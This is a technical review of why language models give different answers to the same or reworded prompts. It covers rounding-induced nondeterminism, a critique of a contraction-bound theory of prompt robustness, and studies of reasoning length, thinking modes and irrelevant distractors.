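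Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with its reasoning mode off, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the software kept the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical, but generation was slower.

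Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. The table gives standard deviations across these combinations in BF16. AIME'24 has 30 competition problems, and MATH500 has 500 easier ones.

| Model | Accuracy, AIME'24 | Accuracy, MATH500 | Tokens per answer, AIME'24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 points | 1.04 points | 9,190 |
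| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 points | 1.59 points | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 points | 0.83 points | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 points | 0.94 points | 119 |

The first two models reason at length, and their answers varied far more in length than those of the other two. This is partly because the set-up allowed them 32,768 tokens and the other two only 2,048. Yuan and colleagues also found that the top two candidate tokens often have very similar probabilities in reasoning models. In one example, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, and "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. The gap between their logits shrank from 0.125 to almost zero. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so for logits of that size a single rounding step would be enough to cause this change.

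More precise arithmetic nearly eliminated the splits. Over 90% of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers on MATH500 diverged between set-ups in BF16, but only 2.2% did in FP32, a 32-bit format whose rounding errors are about 65,000 times smaller. Fast exponential growth in the errors does not easily explain this drop. At a growth rate of 0.1 per token, errors 65,000 times smaller would delay the split by only about 110 tokens, and these chains often run to thousands. A 3,000-token delay would require a rate below 0.004. Occasional flips at near-ties, which smaller errors make rarer, fit the result better.

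Later measurements support this. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters in BF16 and in FP16, a more precise 16-bit format. Between 49% and 100% of texts differed, depending on the model and task. For the smallest model on 100 GSM8K problems, the median gap between the top two token scores was about 0.00001 at the point where texts split, compared with 5.9 in matched texts that stayed identical. Of the 59 splits, 30 were exact ties. The rounding error that had built up in the layers before the output did not predict which tokens would flip.

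Du and colleagues then recalculated the logits in FP32 whenever the gap was below 0.001, which happened at about 1% of steps. On one type of processor, this raised the share of identical texts by 22 to 36 percentage points. It stopped helping with batches of eight or more, where errors from earlier in the network dominated.

Widening the gap between the top two tokens also helps, but only partly. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) tested extra training that penalized small gaps. On GSM8K, token flips due to batching fell by 35% and the share of texts that diverged fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The training made small gaps less common, but the remaining flips had the same median gap as before, 0.125.

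Two runs can produce identical text even when their token probabilities differ, whether the difference comes from a changed prompt or from the software running the model. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared programs that run the same model and found that their token probabilities had already drifted apart while they were still producing the same tokens. The drift was larger in reasoning models.

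### Different wording and different answers

A split in the text often doesn't change the answer. Feynman was born in Queens, which is in New York City, so both continuations were correct. In the bird-seed problem, "Each day he uses one cup" and "Every morning he uses half a cup" both lead to 90 cups if the rest of the reasoning is correct. Flips happen where the model rates two tokens almost equally, and one reason it might do so is that either can lead to a correct answer.

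Sometimes the flip does change the answer. *Phantom Gains* (2026) describes a geometry problem that a model answered twice from an identical prompt at temperature zero. One answer took 840 tokens and the other 1,595, and only one was right. An evaluation that treated the right answer as the result before training and the wrong one as the result after would have recorded a lost ability, even though the same unchanged model produced both.

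Average accuracy is a poor guide to how often this happens. On MATH500, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04 points, although nearly all of its texts diverged. But if each problem's result varies independently, about 108 of the 500 problems could be coin tosses between right and wrong and still produce that figure, because the tosses mostly cancel out in the average. On AIME'24, which has only 30 problems, the standard deviation was 9.15 points. That is about the most that independent results could produce, since 30 coin tosses have a standard deviation of 9.1 points. A standard deviation from 12 runs is imprecise, so this doesn't show that every answer was a toss-up, but much of the contrast between 9.15 and 1.04 comes from the number of problems.

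Comparing the runs problem by problem is more informative. Du and colleagues found that switching between BF16 and FP16 changed whether Qwen2.5-3B's answer was correct on 19% of GSM8K problems. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, only 26.2% of the same model's programs were identical, but 97.6% had the same pass-or-fail result when tested. Programs can differ in variable names and comments and still do the same thing, while one wrong number in an arithmetic chain can make the final answer wrong.

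Output fluctuation compares only final answers, so harmless splits don't affect it. They do affect the distance between hidden states, which can be as large after a harmless split as after a damaging one. A large hidden-state shift in the middle of a written chain therefore isn't by itself a sign that the answer is likely to change.

### Why no single γ covers a written chain

Choosing a token, like rounding a number, has no Lipschitz constant, so the smooth bound doesn't cover it. Two hidden states on the same side of the boundary between two tokens produce the same token, so the choice multiplies their difference by zero. If they lie on opposite sides and the tokens' embeddings are 1 apart, the choice multiplies a difference of 0.001 by 1,000 and a difference of 0.00001 by 100,000. The assumption that γ is below 1 therefore fails at the boundaries, even if a chain rarely comes near one.

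The average difference over many chains can still appear to contract. Suppose a difference of size s flips the token in a fraction 2s of cases, and each flip creates a difference of 0.4. The average difference after the step is then 0.8s, just as if γ were 0.8. But for s = 0.01, the difference disappears in 98% of cases and grows to 0.4 in the other 2%. Wang and colleagues' estimates of γ, all below 1, may describe such an average. That would help predict how much a set of answers varies, but it wouldn't guarantee that the difference shrinks for a particular prompt.

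We can instead use the gaps to find a size below which a prompt change is guaranteed to leave a written chain unchanged. Until a token flips, both runs have the same text, so we can check each step separately. Suppose a prompt change δ moves every gap by at most 5‖δ‖, and the gaps in a chain of four tokens are 2.0, 0.9, 3.1 and 0.4. The text is certain to stay identical if ‖δ‖ is below 0.4/5 = 0.08. If the chain continues with a token whose gap is 0.1, the limit drops to 0.02. Adding tokens can lower this limit but never raise it. Extra steps can still help preserve the answer, even if the wording changes, because the model may correct an earlier mistake.

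## Measured fluctuation against number of steps and vector size

Wang and colleagues tested their conclusions on four language models. Answers varied less from prompt to prompt when the models reasoned in more steps, and varied more on questions whose embeddings had larger norms. They interpret both trends as confirming their theorems. But the experiments compare different questions and different models, not the same question at different lengths, so we can't tell how much of either trend is due to the number of steps or the size of the norms.

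### Models, questions and prompts

Llama2-7b and Llama3.1-8b are ordinary chat models. The other two models, Qwen3-8b in its thinking mode and Llama-R1-8b, are reasoning models. Llama-R1-8b is a Llama3.1 model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. All four answered 500 open-answer problems from MATH and multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA. MMLU-Pro covers 14 academic fields and gives ten options per question. GPQA has 448 graduate-level science questions with four options each.

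Each model answered every question once under each of its 11 to 29 prompts, at temperature zero. The table gives the average accuracy and the output fluctuation (OF).

| Model | MATH | OF | MMLU-Pro | OF | GPQA | OF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 14.2% | 0.475 | 11.2% | 0.622 | 17.5% | 0.509 |
| Llama3.1-8b | 45.8% | 0.366 | 41.0% | 0.350 | 26.6% | 0.467 |
| Llama-R1-8b | 64.8% | 0.158 | 44.8% | 0.292 | 28.5% | 0.371 |
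| Qwen3-8b | 77.2% | 0.097 | 46.9% | 0.162 | 37.3% | 0.214 |

On every dataset, the more accurate models were also more consistent. The models' ranking stayed the same when all four used Qwen3's prompts, although Llama2's fluctuation on MATH rose from 0.475 to 0.653. Llama2 had 13 prompts instead of 14 and its accuracy fell by only two points, so the fluctuation score evidently depends a lot on which prompts are used. Larger models also fluctuated less. The 70-billion-parameter Llama3.1 had half the fluctuation of the 8-billion one on GPQA (0.232).

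Some of this link between accuracy and consistency is automatic. A question has one correct answer, so correct answers always agree, and if 12 of 13 prompts lead to it, OF can't exceed 0.11. But this doesn't fully explain the differences in consistency. When classifying Amazon reviews by sentiment, Llama3.1, Llama-R1 and Qwen3 all scored about 61%, while their fluctuation ranged from 0.271 down to 0.201.

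The reasoning models scored surprisingly low in these runs. For the same 500 MATH problems, the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 97.4% for Qwen3-8b in thinking mode and 89.1% for Llama-R1-8b, which are 20 and 24 points higher. Even with thinking switched off, Qwen3-8b scores 87.4% in that report. A limit on output length could have cut off long chains before they reached an answer, or the exact-match scoring could have rejected correct answers in an unexpected format.

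On GPQA, at least some replies had no usable answer. If every reply had picked one of the four letters, OF across 20 prompts could not have exceeded 2/log₂ 20 = 0.463, but Llama3.1 averaged 0.467. Llama2's accuracy of 17.5% is also well below the 25% expected from guessing. Some of the measured fluctuation therefore probably comes from answer format.

### Fluctuation against the number of steps

Wang and colleagues counted steps as in *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a set of scores for the quality of written reasoning. ROSCOE treats a chain as a list of steps and checks each one for faults such as repetition or contradiction. A step in this sense is a piece of text, perhaps a sentence or a numbered paragraph, whereas a step in the theory is one application of a fixed function.

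The length of a reasoning step can differ a lot between models. Yuan and colleagues measured an average of about 9,300 tokens per answer for Llama-R1-8b on harder problems. Even a chain a quarter as long, divided into seven steps, would have more than 300 tokens per step, and the network runs once for each token. A step from Llama2, by comparison, may be a single short sentence.

Averaged over all models and datasets, fluctuation was fairly low for one-step chains and higher for slightly longer ones, then generally fell as chains grew to eight steps. Accuracy did not rise steadily as chains grew. Wang and colleagues attribute the low fluctuation at one step to questions that need little reasoning and get the same answer under any prompt. They also note that questions with long chains tend to be harder, which can lower accuracy.

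Both explanations are plausible, but both imply that the questions at one end of the plot differ from those at the other. The models differ too. In the conference version by Wang and colleagues, the separate plots for MATH show chains of at most four steps for Llama3.1, five for Llama2, seven for Llama-R1 and eight for Qwen3, the most consistent model.

This alone could produce a fall. Suppose that the number of steps has no effect, so each model keeps its average MATH fluctuation at every length, and that every model contributes equally at each length where it has chains.

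| Steps | Models with chains of this length | Average OF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | All four | 0.27 |
| 5 | Llama2, Llama-R1, Qwen3 | 0.24 |
| 6 to 7 | Llama-R1, Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| 8 | Qwen3 | 0.10 |

The average falls by almost two thirds only because the less consistent models drop out. Plotting each model separately removes this problem, but the questions still differ from one length to another.

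Within a single model, question difficulty probably biases the result the other way. If hard questions get both longer chains and more varied answers, fluctuation should rise with length, which could hide part of any real steadying effect. The mix of models exaggerates the benefit of length, and we can't tell from the published averages which bias is larger.

It is also unclear how the plot combines step count, which is measured for a single chain, with OF, which is measured over a set of answers. If the software groups a question's answers by step count, an answer that is alone in its group gets an OF of 0 by definition, and unusually long chains are likely to be alone. If long chains ran into an output limit, their missing answers might also count as identical. Either effect would lower the right-hand end of the curve without any gain in robustness.

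### What studies of accuracy found about length

Researchers studying accuracy have faced the same difficulty and found ways around it. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that harder questions needed longer reasoning, but that among several attempts at the same question, the shorter ones were more often correct. A comparison across questions is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a model reasoned longer about one of them.

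In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) collected 16 chains per question from each of ten reasoning models. To control for question difficulty, they subtracted each question's average length and average accuracy before calculating correlations. For most of the models, shorter chains were still more accurate.

Even this does not control for the possibility that a model writes more when an attempt is going badly. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, paired a short and a long chain that answered the same question with the same plan. In the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B, length and accuracy had a correlation of −0.252 before the pairing and almost none after it. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer chain in a pair was correct only half a percentage point less often on MATH.

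Sorting questions by difficulty wouldn't be enough. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod and Stechly (2025) trained transformers from scratch on records of a search algorithm solving mazes, where the number of operations the algorithm performs gives an exact measure of difficulty. The length of the models' chains matched difficulty only loosely, and mainly on mazes similar to those in training. Two equally hard questions may therefore get chains of different lengths because one is more familiar to the model, and the familiar one may also get steadier answers.

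### Asking for exactly K steps

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues tried to control the number of reasoning steps by adding "You MUST reason in exactly K steps" to the prompt, for every K from 1 to 16. Fluctuation again fell at first, then levelled off and began to vary up and down. They took this to confirm that even infinitely long reasoning cannot remove the effect of a prompt change, and saw no need to test more than 16 steps.

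Requesting a set number of steps, K, is a good idea because every question can then appear at every length. But the models often wrote a different number of steps than requested, and the plot uses the number they wrote, so length again depends partly on the model and the question. The same problem arises in medical trials when patients don't take their assigned treatment, and researchers usually handle it by comparing the groups as assigned. Plotting fluctuation against the requested K would have kept most of the benefit of the design.

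A plateau at 16 steps also doesn't establish a limit, because fluctuation might start falling again at 100 steps if a model then has room to redo the whole problem. Under Wang and colleagues' theory, the bound can take more than 16 steps to settle. With γ = 0.896, the highest value they fitted, it would still be about 17% short of its final level after 16 steps.

Fluctuation above zero also doesn't have to come from changes to the prompt. As the previous section described, rounding errors can make a model give different answers to an identical prompt at temperature zero. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), another version of the study by Yuan and colleagues, reports that changing the hardware set-up can change the length of a response by up to 9,000 tokens. Without repeated runs of the same prompt, we don't know how much fluctuation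 to expect when the prompt stays the same.

### Why the fall does not confirm the bound

Under the model's assumption that both runs start from the same hidden state, Theorem 1's bound is lowest after one step and then rises. The measured fluctuation is also low after one step and higher soon after, but it later falls while the bound keeps rising.

This doesn't refute the theorem, because only a hidden-state shift larger than the bound would. Checking for such a shift requires values for A and C, which Wang and colleagues don't report. Theorem 1 is compatible with a falling, rising or flat curve, so none of these could have been much evidence for it.

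The fall may still be a real effect of reasoning, but one the theorem doesn't cover. A model can correct a misreading of the question as it reasons. Its confidence in its answer may also rise, which widens the gap between the best answer and the next and so raises the tolerance R. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models are steadier because of this rise in confidence and their longer chains. The formula for the tolerable radius treats R as fixed, so it doesn't account for an increase along the chain.

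### The fitted values of γ

Wang and colleagues need γ to be below 1, so they estimated it from data. For each question, they measured the size of the prompt change and of the resulting hidden-state shift at various numbers of steps. They then treated the inequality in Theorem 1 as an equation and chose the γ that fitted best.

| Fitted γ | Llama-R1-8b | Llama2-7b | Qwen3-8b | Llama3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
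| MATH | 0.879 | 0.662 | 0.754 | 0.476 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.896 | 0.892 | 0.744 | 0.218 |
| GPQA | 0.871 | 0.671 | 0.015 | 0.014 |

All twelve values of γ are below 1, but the method can't show that the true constants are also below 1. For given A and C, the bound rises with γ, so setting the bound equal to a measured shift gives the smallest γ consistent with that shift. The true constant may be much larger.

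A step that isn't a contraction can pass this check. Suppose f(h, x) = −1.2h + x, so that γ is 1.2 and C is 1, and the prompt changes by 0.1. The hidden states then differ by 0.1 after one step, 0.02 after two and 0.124 after three, and the difference eventually grows without limit. If we observe only the third step and use the tight form of the bound, setting 0.1(1 + γ + γ²) equal to 0.124 gives γ = 0.2.

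Another problem is that least squares fits a curve through the middle of the data. A Lipschitz constant has to cover the worst case, so the curve should lie above every point. The fit may also fail to separate γ from C when chains vary little in length. For example, after three steps, γ = 0.5 with C = 1 and γ = 0.2 with C = 1.41 give nearly the same bound.

The estimated Lipschitz constants look odd, because a model's constant has to hold for all its inputs, yet Qwen3's estimate is 0.754 on MATH and 0.015 on GPQA. At 0.015, a single step would erase 98.5% of any existing difference, and steps after the first would barely lower the bound. Llama-R1 has higher estimates than Llama3.1 on all three datasets, which should make it less robust, but its answers fluctuated less on all three. Different values of A, C or R could explain this, but without those values the fitted γ doesn't predict which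 model is steadier.

A per-step factor calculated from the end of a chain is only a guess about what each step does, but it can be checked by varying the number of steps. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) did this with robot-control models. One model that refines its plan in 12 internal iterations amplified disturbances 8.22 times as much as a model without reasoning. If every iteration multiplied the disturbance by the same factor, that factor would be 1.192, since 1.192¹² is about 8.2. When the study varied the number of iterations, the results ruled out this kind of growth.

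### Prompt changes, embeddings and hidden states

Wang and colleagues also correlated fluctuation with three sizes, using one data point per question. Squaring each correlation gives the share of the variation in OF that a straight line accounts for.

| Quantity | Correlation with OF | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the prompt change | 0.619 | 38% |
| Norm of the input embedding | 0.506 | 26% |
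| Norm of the final hidden state | 0.229 | 5% |

The first result is the least surprising, since prompts that differ more should produce more varied answers. It is consistent with a bound proportional to ‖δ‖, but also with almost any other theory. Fluctuation was already considerable for changes smaller than 0.1 and stopped rising above about 0.2, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the ceiling on normalized entropy.

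The correlation with the embedding norm holds within each dataset (0.415 on MATH, 0.541 on GPQA and 0.634 on MMLU-Pro), so mixing datasets can't fully explain it. But each figure pools all four models. If the less consistent models happen to have longer embedding vectors, the correlation would appear even if the norm made no difference within any one model.

The norm may also be a proxy for prompt length. In Wang and colleagues' model, the prompt's vector is all its token embeddings joined end to end, so its norm grows with the square root of the number of tokens, provided the tokens' vectors are about equally long. A rise from 60 to 70, where they saw fluctuation jump, would then correspond to 36% more tokens. Longer questions contain more details to misread, so models may well answer them less consistently. Comparing questions of equal length, one model at a time, would show whether the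 norm predicts fluctuation independently of length.

They interpret the jump as a threshold beyond which most prompt changes exceed the radius in Theorem 2. But that radius shrinks smoothly as the norm grows, with no threshold at 60 or 70. The theorem also gives no guarantee at the measured norms, as the section on linear self-attention showed. Pooling several models in one plot could also produce a jump where one model's questions begin.

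The evidence for hidden states is weak, and Wang and colleagues themselves say the change in fluctuation is not significant overall. They suggest that γ depends on the largest possible norm rather than the norm in a given case, and that normalization dampens the effect. They see the narrow range of most norms as a sign that trained models keep their vectors short to resist disturbances, but normalization would narrow the range even if this did not help models resist them.

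### Choosing the prompt with the smallest norms

Wang and colleagues turned their theory into a method for choosing prompts. For each question, they try every candidate prompt, multiply the norm of the input embedding by the norm of the final hidden state, and keep the answer from the prompt with the smallest product. In Theorem 2, a smaller product lowers γ, which enlarges the tolerable radius. The table compares this method's accuracy with that of the base prompt and that of the best of the three optimizers that supplied the candidates.

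| Model and dataset | Base prompt | Best optimizer | Smallest norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8b, MATH | 46.8% | 47.0% | 47.2% |
| Llama3.1-8b, MMLU-Pro | 45.7% | 48.1% | 49.0% |
| Llama3.1-8b, GPQA | 23.7% | 27.6% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-8b, MATH | 77.4% | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-8b, MMLU-Pro | 42.3% | 45.9% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3-8b, GPQA | 37.1% | 38.4% | 38.4% |

In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues give the advantage as 1.5 points, which matches the average margin over the best optimizer. More than half of that comes from Llama3.1 on GPQA, and without that case the average is 0.9. The method ties with an optimizer in two of the six cases. On MATH, where each problem is worth 0.2 points, it solved one more problem than the base prompt with Qwen3 and two more with Llama3.1. The base prompt did worse than guessing in the GPQA case with the large gain, so better-formatted answers may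 have contributed to that gain.

The theory only loosely supports the rule. The hidden-state norm also enters Theorem 2 outside the product, through C, so a smaller product can come with a smaller radius. In the example from the section on linear self-attention, halving R_x and raising R_h from 1 to 1.8 lowers the product by 10% but shrinks the radius from 0.150 to 0.066. A large radius also guarantees only that the answer is stable, and a stable answer can be wrong. If the embedding norm mostly reflects prompt length, the method may amount to preferring short prompts, which could be done directly with much less computation.

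Choosing a prompt by norms takes considerable computation, because finding the final hidden state requires a full run of the model for every candidate. Wang and colleagues consider this comparable to other optimizers, which also run each candidate on an evaluation set. But those optimizers can do this once and use the chosen prompt for every later question, while choosing by norms requires running all the candidates again for each question. For Llama3.1 on MATH, that is 29 runs per question. Those runs already produce 29 answers, so taking the most common one would require no more runs. Comparing the method with such a vote would show whether the norms are worth calculating.

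### A test that would separate length from difficulty

The simplest way to hold difficulty constant is to stop the same chain at several points. For example, a model could reason about one question worded 12 ways with the same meaning. Software would interrupt each chain after 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens and make the model answer from what it has written so far. Every length then has the same questions, models and prompts, so differences in these cannot explain a trend across lengths.

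The model should also answer the original wording 12 times, under the same server conditions, to show how much its answers vary when the prompt stays the same. These answers form 66 pairs. The share of pairs that disagree is a convenient measure because, unlike OF, it doesn't depend systematically on the number of prompts. For example, if 30% of pairs with different wordings and 20% of pairs with identical wordings disagree after 500 tokens, the change in wording adds 10 percentage points. If the figures after 4,000 tokens are 12% and 11%, it adds only one point, and almost all the remaining disagreement has some other source.

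Questions of middling difficulty would be the most informative. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared the length of each chain with that of other chains for the same question, and found that length mattered mainly when a model could solve the question some of the time. Accuracy stayed high on easy questions at nearly every length, and stayed low on the hardest ones.

An interrupted chain isn't quite the same as one written to be short. A second version of the test could therefore ask at random for brief or thorough reasoning, phrase that request the same way for every prompt wording, and compare results by requested length.

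Neither version would separate the effect of the number of tokens from the effect of how the model uses them. In the pairs that Wang and Reid compared, extra elaboration or restatement was no more common when the longer chain won than when it lost, but extra checking was, at least for some families of models. If the same holds for consistency, a long chain that never goes back to the question may be no more consistent than a short one.

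## Whether more reasoning steadies current models

Reasoning makes most models more accurate on both original and altered prompts, but it closes little of the gap between them. In a large test on Claude Opus 4.5, chain of thought reduced the accuracy lost to typing errors and similar changes by less than half a percentage point. When the prompt contains irrelevant text, longer reasoning sometimes lowers accuracy. Most of this evidence comes from running the same model on the same questions with more and less reasoning, whereas Wang and colleagues compared different questions and models.

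Most of these studies measure lost accuracy, which can miss many changed answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models several rewordings of each question. They compared each model's answer to the original wording with its most common answer across all the wordings. For GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, the two answers differed on 12.7% of questions, but accuracy differed by only 1.5 points.

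### Typing errors with and without a chain

Romanou and colleagues measured how much accuracy Claude Opus 4.5 lost to small prompt changes on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with and without chain of thought. They used the word-level changes that did the most damage: typing errors, missing function words such as "the", and extra spaces.

| Prompting | Original prompts | Changed prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
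| Answer only | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 points |
| Chain of thought | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 points |

The loss is 0.41 points, or about 15%, smaller with chain of thought (the paper reports 17%). The estimated benefit is 0.7 or 0.8 points in a regression that accounts for differences between benchmarks and kinds of change (p ≈ 0.005).

Even this small benefit may only reflect higher overall accuracy. The prompt changes raised the share of wrong answers from 8.0% to 10.8% without chain of thought and from 7.0% to 9.4% with it, an increase of about a third in both cases. Chain of thought removed about 13% of the errors whether or not the prompt had been changed.

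Romanou and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only as long as the altered prompt doesn't damage the reasoning too. A second model, GPT-5, rated the reasoning chains from 0 to 100, and its ratings were 2 to 3 points lower for altered prompts. Higher-rated chains were also more often correct. But GPT-5 saw the correct answer while rating, so its scores may partly reflect correctness, even though it was instructed to ignore it.

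In their main tests, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost more accuracy than Claude Opus 4.5 (5.1 points against 2.6, averaged over four groups of prompt changes). They regard GPT-5's result as a lower bound on what it could do with more reasoning. They may be right, but Claude answered without chain of thought, so a lack of reasoning can't fully explain the difference.

### Programs from altered descriptions

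In *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) changed the written description of each programming task in seven ways but left the function's name and inputs intact. Two models of about 7 billion parameters, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, then wrote either the program alone or a pseudocode plan followed by the program.

The table shows how far each change moved the share of tasks solved, as a percentage of the original share. One published entry, 8028, is almost certainly a misprint for 8.028, which fits the entry's place in the paper's ranking.

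| Change | Example | Program only | Pseudocode first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter case | "iNpUt" | 9.7 | 12.7 |
| Swapped letters | "fucntion" | 15.8 | 16.7 |
| Replaced letters | "numver" | 14.5 | 19.7 |
| Synonym added | "sort and arrange" for "sort" | 12.5 | 8.0 |
| Synonym substituted | "locate" for "find" | 16.3 | 8.0 |
| Different inflection | "returned" for "returns" | 10.1 | 22.1 |
| Translation to another language and back | Whole description | 10.3 | 6.4 |

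Reasoning halved the effect of substituted synonyms and more than doubled that of inflections. The average effect of the seven changes was nearly equal for the two ways of prompting, at 12.7 without pseudocode and 13.4 with it. Liu and colleagues suggest that a chain needs intact grammar to stay coherent but is little affected by synonyms. This is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't obviously explain why an inflection like "returned" should do more damage than a misspelling like "numver".

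In these figures, a rise in the pass rate counts as much as a fall. They also include some random variation, because the models sampled their programs at random, and a second run of the original prompt would probably have shown a change too. The number of solved tasks was sometimes very small. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-Coder solved 22 of 298 tasks (7.4%) with a single attempt, so solving two more or fewer would register as a change of 9%.

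In one case, irregular capital letters in the prompt led Qwen2.5-Coder to plan a scheduling program differently. Its original plan queued all the tasks by duration, while the new plan simulated the passage of time and picked from the tasks that had already started. The original plan ignored the start times in the description, so a changed plan isn't necessarily worse.

Some coding failures do not come from misunderstanding the problem, so a better plan would not fix them. When Romanou and colleagues split words in programming prompts, models copied the splits into their programs, where a name like "numbe r" is an error. With word-level changes, the share of HumanEval tasks that Qwen-32B solved fell from 37.2% to 0.9%.

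### Switching thinking on and off

Several recent models have a thinking mode that users can switch off, so researchers can compare the same weights with and without it. The comparison is sometimes imperfect. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares the two modes in five families of frontier models. It notes that Gemini 3 Flash still reasons a little at its lowest setting, and that providers may use different amounts of computation in thinking mode.

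*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how much a source's style affects whether a model relies on it, using three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B. Sources written in the language of careful research had more influence both with and without thinking. Thinking changed the size of the effect, and Claude Haiku 4.5 relied on the sources less when it was thinking. Replacing valid statistics with impossible ones should have made the models rely on a source less, but it made almost no difference, with or without thinking.

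Two other comparisons measure accuracy on unchanged prompts, so they show only whether thinking helps. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of common-sense puzzles, thinking added 3.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, but lowered scores in several categories. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, Qwen3.6-27B did better without thinking when the prompt included one worked example. Gemma4-31B scored about the same with and without thinking on four tasks where its scores were close to perfect.

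*From Reasoning Depth to Reasoning Breadth* (2026) also measures accuracy, but on original and perturbed questions that require linking several clues. Thinking helped every model in English. In Chinese, it helped less and slightly lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score. The benefit of thinking on perturbed questions showed no consistent trend.

### Irrelevant text

Adding irrelevant text harms accuracy much more than a typo does. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven reasoning models on 11 datasets after adding an unrelated document, an unrelated chat history or a misleading passage written to resemble the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average accuracy fell by 9% with the unrelated document and by 38% with the misleading passage.

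Much of the largest drop they report, 80.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model, comes from their use of the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can pull close to zero. This model scored 0.8% on one dataset. With an ordinary average, its drop would be about 45%. Strong models also lost relatively little on competition mathematics. With the misleading passage, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 87.7% to 83.2% and gpt-oss-120b from 93% to 90%.

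The amount of irrelevant text also matters. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated the word problems in their GSM-DC benchmark from diagrams of how the quantities depend on each other, so they could add distractors without changing the solution. They counted a chain as correct only if every step was correct. On five-step problems, increasing the number of distractors from one to 15 lowered Grok-3-Beta's score from 43% to 19% and GPT-4.1's from 26% to 2%, though final-answer accuracy fell less.

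Yang and colleagues conclude that distractors do more damage in problems that need more steps. They describe the error rate as proportional to a power of the number of distractors, and for Grok-3-Beta the exponent rises from 0.11 on two-step problems to 0.49 on five-step ones. The second exponent can't hold over the whole range, because the error rate is already 57% with one distractor and multiplying it by 3.8, as the exponent implies for 15 distractors, would put it above 100%. In any case, the number of steps here is a property of the problem, so the result doesn't show what happens when a model reasons longer about the same problem.

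Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether more reasoning steadies models in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. Their prompts name two things, such as an apple and an orange, add one to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and then ask how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. They varied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled version, the prompt asked for a certain amount of thinking. In the natural version, the model answered each question five times, and they ranked the answers by length.

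Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy dropped to between 85% and 90% as its chains grew. This happened in both versions, so the extra reasoning probably caused the drop. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors, but only in the natural version, so it may have written long chains because it was already having trouble with the question. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and when the distractors were pieces of Python code, it became more accurate with a larger thinking budget.

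In the transcripts, the reasoning often considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant statements, apparently in an attempt to use everything in the prompt. The decline seems to depend on the kind of distractor. Gema and colleagues found none on standard sets of arithmetic problems, including GSM-IC, which adds an irrelevant sentence to each problem. Lee and colleagues also report that longer chains were less accurate when the prompt contained distractors, but the models chose the length of those chains, so, as with DeepSeek R1, it is unclear whether the length caused the lower accuracy.

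### Larger thinking budgets

Even without distractors, extra reasoning eventually stops helping. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) made two 32-billion-parameter models reason about 60 competition problems with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens. The software added "Wait" if a model tried to stop early and forced an answer when the budget ran out.

| Budget in tokens | R1-32B | s1-32B |
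|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

The levelling off is clear, but the final decline is doubtful. Zhou and colleagues describe the test as using one fixed answer per problem. Each of the 60 problems would then be worth 1.7 points, so the result couldn't drop by only 0.9.

They also counted changed answers and report that R1-32B lost more right answers than it gained beyond about 7,000 tokens. These counts conflict with the reported accuracies. Between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, they list 61 changes from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, which would lower accuracy, but their table shows accuracy rising from 53.8% to 54.9%.

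Their examples still show how a model can lose a correct answer. In a counting problem, R1-32B had the correct answer of 220 after 4,000 tokens. It then rechecked its work, concluded that it had counted some cases twice and changed its answer to 198. Zhou and colleagues read 80 losses of correct answers and put about two thirds of them in this category. The checking that lets reasoning models recover from inserted errors can therefore also lead them to abandon a correct answer.

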